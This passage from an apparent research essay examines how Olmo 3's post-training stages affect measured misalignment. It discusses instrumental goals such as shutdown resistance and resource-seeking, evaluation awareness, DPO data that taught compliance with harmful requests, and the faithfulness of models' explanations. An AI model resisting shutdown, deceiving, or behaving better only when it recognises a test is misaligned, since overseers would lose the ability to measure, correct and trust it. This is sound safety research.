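To check those verdicts, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same responses. They report that the two judges agreed on 68.75% of responses on average and 88.16% at the final checkpoint, and they take the second figure as support for the final checkpoint's result.

The detailed figures suggest a more worrying explanation, that Gemini may have given every response a zero. After SFT, GPT-4o flagged 19 responses and the judges agreed on 57, exactly the number GPT-4o did not flag. At the final checkpoint, it flagged 9 and they agreed on 67, which is again the number it did not flag. The average gap between the judges' scores also equalled GPT-4o's average score at both checkpoints, 0.303 after SFT and 0.224 at the end. All-zero scores from Gemini would produce these matches, and the figures from the other checkpoints fit almost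 as closely.

Gemini may have detected hardly any of the behaviour, or the software may have recorded missing scores as zeros. In either case, agreement rose at the end only because GPT-4o flagged fewer responses. The whole trajectory would then depend on GPT-4o's scores, and human ratings of even a few dozen responses from SFT, DPO and the final model would be a very useful check on them.

### From stated choices to conduct

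An InstrumentalEval item describes a situation, such as running a conference or facing shutdown, and the model writes a response without actually being in that situation. The response is still useful, because an agent that writes a deceptive plan may go on to follow it. But an agent can also misbehave without writing anything suspicious. In one training run described earlier, software agents learned to find the fix by searching the project's history, which a questionnaire about deception might have missed.

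The result is also weak evidence about agentic RL. Most of Olmo 3's RLVR rewards right answers to self-contained problems, where gaining resources or avoiding shutdown brings no benefit. An agent trained on long tasks in a shared computer system might well earn more reward by taking extra permissions or keeping a process running.

To test whether the checkpoints resist shutdown, a researcher could give each one a terminal and a long task, and place a notice in the files saying that an administrator will stop the process before the task is finished. The researcher would then measure how often the agent interferes with the shutdown script, with and without the notice. Olmo 3's Instruct branch would suit this test better than its Think branch, whose post-training included no function-calling data. An early Think checkpoint might leave the script alone only because it can't write a working command.

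### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

The rise at DPO raises the question of which training examples caused it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, developed a method that could help to answer this. It describes both the change in behaviour and each DPO example as a direction in the model's activations, then looks for examples that point the same way:

1. They give a prompt to the SFT and DPO checkpoints and collect both responses. They run both texts through the SFT model, average its activations over each response, and subtract the SFT response's average from the DPO response's. This gives the direction of the change.
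2. For each DPO training pair, they run the preferred and rejected responses through the SFT model and subtract in the same way. This gives the direction in which the pair pushes the model.
3. They rank the pairs by cosine similarity to the change in behaviour.

In symbols, the score of a training pair $d$ for a prompt $p$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(d) = \cos\big(\bar{a}(p, r_{\mathrm{DPO}}) - \bar{a}(p, r_{\mathrm{SFT}}),\ \bar{a}(p_d, r_d^{+}) - \bar{a}(p_d, r_d^{-})\big)$$

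where $\bar{a}$ is the SFT model's average activation over a response, and $r_d^{+}$ and $r_d^{-}$ are the preferred and rejected responses.

The method can also find behaviours that nobody thought to look for. Scoring many prompts against many training pairs produces a grid. Clustering its rows and columns groups prompts on which the model's behaviour changed in similar ways, together with the training pairs that push the model towards that change. On OLMo 2 7B, one cluster showed that DPO had taught the model to use more bold text. Another contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model sometimes answered, often when the request ended with a harmless instruction such as a word limit.

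In many of the matching training pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused. Nobody included these pairs on purpose, since Ai2 sampled responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. Some of the pairs are mild, such as a high-scoring one in which the preferred response is a mock-medieval insult that many users would also prefer to the refusal.

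To test whether the pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri changed 30,000 of the 378,341 pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They measured how often the model responded harmfully to 120 requests with a harmless instruction attached, sampling 100 responses to each. With the original data, 7.63% of responses were harmful.

| Change to 30,000 pairs | Pairs chosen by the method | Pairs chosen at random |
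|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 2.86% | 6.67% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses | 1.66% | 4.96% |

This is good causal evidence, because removing random pairs made little difference. The effect of the swap is harder to interpret. Swapping random pairs also lowered the rate by more than a third, probably because contradictory examples weaken DPO in general. The swap also reduced the model's score on school mathematics from 72.5% to 68.2%, while removing the chosen pairs did not reduce it. Each figure comes from a single training run. Removing different numbers of random pairs gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, so differences of about one percentage point between methods mean little.

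When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, the simpler method of having a language model pick the most toxic ones lowered the rate to 3.48%, compared with 5.13% for their own method. Their method did better when they removed 30,000 pairs, and ranking the whole dataset with it cost about $30, compared with $500 for the language model.

Removing every pair that involved four over-represented source models lowered the rate to 1.17%. However, those models wrote more than 92,000 of the preferred responses, and no control run removed the same number of pairs at random.

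The same clustering found a group of harmful role-play requests on which Olmo 3 7B's harmful response rate rose from 39.3% after SFT to 70.0% after DPO. Those prompts came from a cluster in which the two checkpoints already differed, so 70.0% is not the model's rate on role-play requests in general. Ai2 built the Olmo 3 preference pairs by preferring a large Qwen model's response to a small one's, so a pair in which the large model answered the request and the small one refused would favour compliance. Retraining Olmo 3 without such pairs would test whether they caused the increase, but Xiao and Aranguri did not do this.

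The role-play result may explain the rise on InstrumentalEval. Both tests give the model a scenario and prompt it to go along, and both rates rose at DPO. If greater compliance is the cause, the 18 newly flagged items should match the same training pairs as the role-play requests. A researcher could check this without training any models.

The method can't yet explain the later fall, because RLVR has no preferred and rejected responses. High-reward and low-reward attempts at the same problem might replace them, but only if the developer saved those attempts. Xiao and Aranguri have not tested their method on SFT or reinforcement learning.

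In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) study SFT data through the text of the examples instead of activations. They look for prompt features that happen to coincide with a behaviour in one part of the training data. For example, a coding dataset written in formal language could teach a model to answer formal questions with code. They found similar failures in commercial models. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Their tracing tool needs public training data, so they applied it to Tülu 3. Many of the final model's failures had identifiable causes in the SFT data, despite the later DPO and reinforcement learning. An unwanted behaviour in a final checkpoint may therefore originate long before the stage that made it noticeable.

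Ai2 describes a third approach, influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document affected a model's answer to a question. Matlin and Chakraborty used them on Olmo 3 to study which kinds of writing support a given ability. They chose Olmo 3 because the method works only if outsiders can confirm which documents the model trained on.

### Does the model notice the test?

A model may behave better on a safety test if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If this awareness grows during training, the measured rate of bad behaviour could fall only because the model has become better at spotting tests.

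Heidari and colleagues also measured how often each Olmo 3 checkpoint mentions being evaluated. They sampled three responses to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and had GPT-5.4 grade them. The table shows the percentage of responses with any sign of awareness, and the percentage in which the model either said explicitly that it was being tested or changed its behaviour because of it.

| Checkpoint | 7B, any sign | 7B, explicit | 32B, any sign | 32B, explicit |
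|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| SFT | 3.7 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| DPO | 2.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Think | 3.2 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.1 |

The biggest relative increase comes with SFT at both sizes. RLVR then adds 2.3 points at 32B, which is probably a real change given 3,000 responses per checkpoint. But all of the growth is in responses that GPT-5.4 graded as weak or ambiguous. Explicit awareness is most common in the base models, where it appears in 10 to 16 responses.

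A model's responses may also be a poor guide to its internal representations. Across all models and layers, the correlation between the probe's score for a prompt and the judge's score for the response stayed below 0.19. However, the probe may be partly detecting style, because Heidari and colleagues tested it on telling real chats from benchmark questions, which differ in style as well as purpose. Still, steering towards the evaluation side made models mention tests more often, and this effect grew with each stage of Olmo 3's post-training.

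Released checkpoints now allow a closer look at the jump between the base model and SFT. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a set of files on Hugging Face, repeats the first 100 steps of Ai2's 32B Think SFT run with the data in the same order. It contains checkpoints from steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. They were made for tracing evaluation awareness, but the page gives no results. If most of the jump happened within those steps, the model probably picked up the behaviour along with the general style of the thinking traces. A slow rise over the rest of SFT would suggest that it learned the behaviour from particular examples. With 3,000 responses per checkpoint, a rate near 3% has a standard error of at least 0.3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a jump of the size in the table.

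Reinforcement learning seems to have had a much larger effect in one OpenAI training run. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that stated awareness rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. Apollo Research and OpenAI published the finding in September 2025. The checkpoints are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the rise was gradual or which tasks caused it. The figures also can't be compared directly with Olmo 3's, because the prompts and scoring differed.

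Hobbhahn also described steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic suppressed some internal features related to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Recognising tests could similarly explain part of Olmo 3's late fall on InstrumentalEval. Stated awareness in the 7B model rose by less than a point between DPO and the final checkpoint, far too little to account for a fall of 26 points, so the model would mostly have to be recognising tests without saying so. Steering the final model away from the evaluation direction and repeating the 76 items would test this explanation. If the rate climbed back towards 38%, that would suggest the fall had more to do with recognising tests than with the model's goals.

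### Explanations that predict behaviour

Not every safety-related trait gets worse across the checkpoints. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's explanations of its answers are faithful, meaning they reflect how the model decides. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

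For example, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts heart disease and explains why. A second model then has to guess what the first will say about a patient who differs in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

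If the second model guesses right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, NSG is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. Mayne and colleagues found values between 11% and 37% for 18 models. The explanations can still mislead. GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

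They also applied the measure to Olmo 3's checkpoints and cautiously concluded that faithfulness may increase throughout post-training. More consistent answers could produce the same trend, because nobody can fully predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. Olmo 3's responses become much less varied at SFT, so its NSG could rise there even if its explanations did not improve. Asking each checkpoint the same questions several times would show how high its NSG could go and whether its explanations came closer to that limit.

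Better general explanations could also raise NSG without any gain in self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply. Tracking this difference across Olmo 3's checkpoints would test more directly whether post-training makes a model better at reporting its own decisions.

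Faithfulness can also improve without a matching gain in ability. In Dalton's addition tests, the DPO checkpoint's answers were about as sensitive to its written carries as the final model's, but DPO did not improve accuracy by a comparable amount. For a monitor to rely on a model's written reasoning, the answer must depend on that reasoning, even when the answer is wrong.
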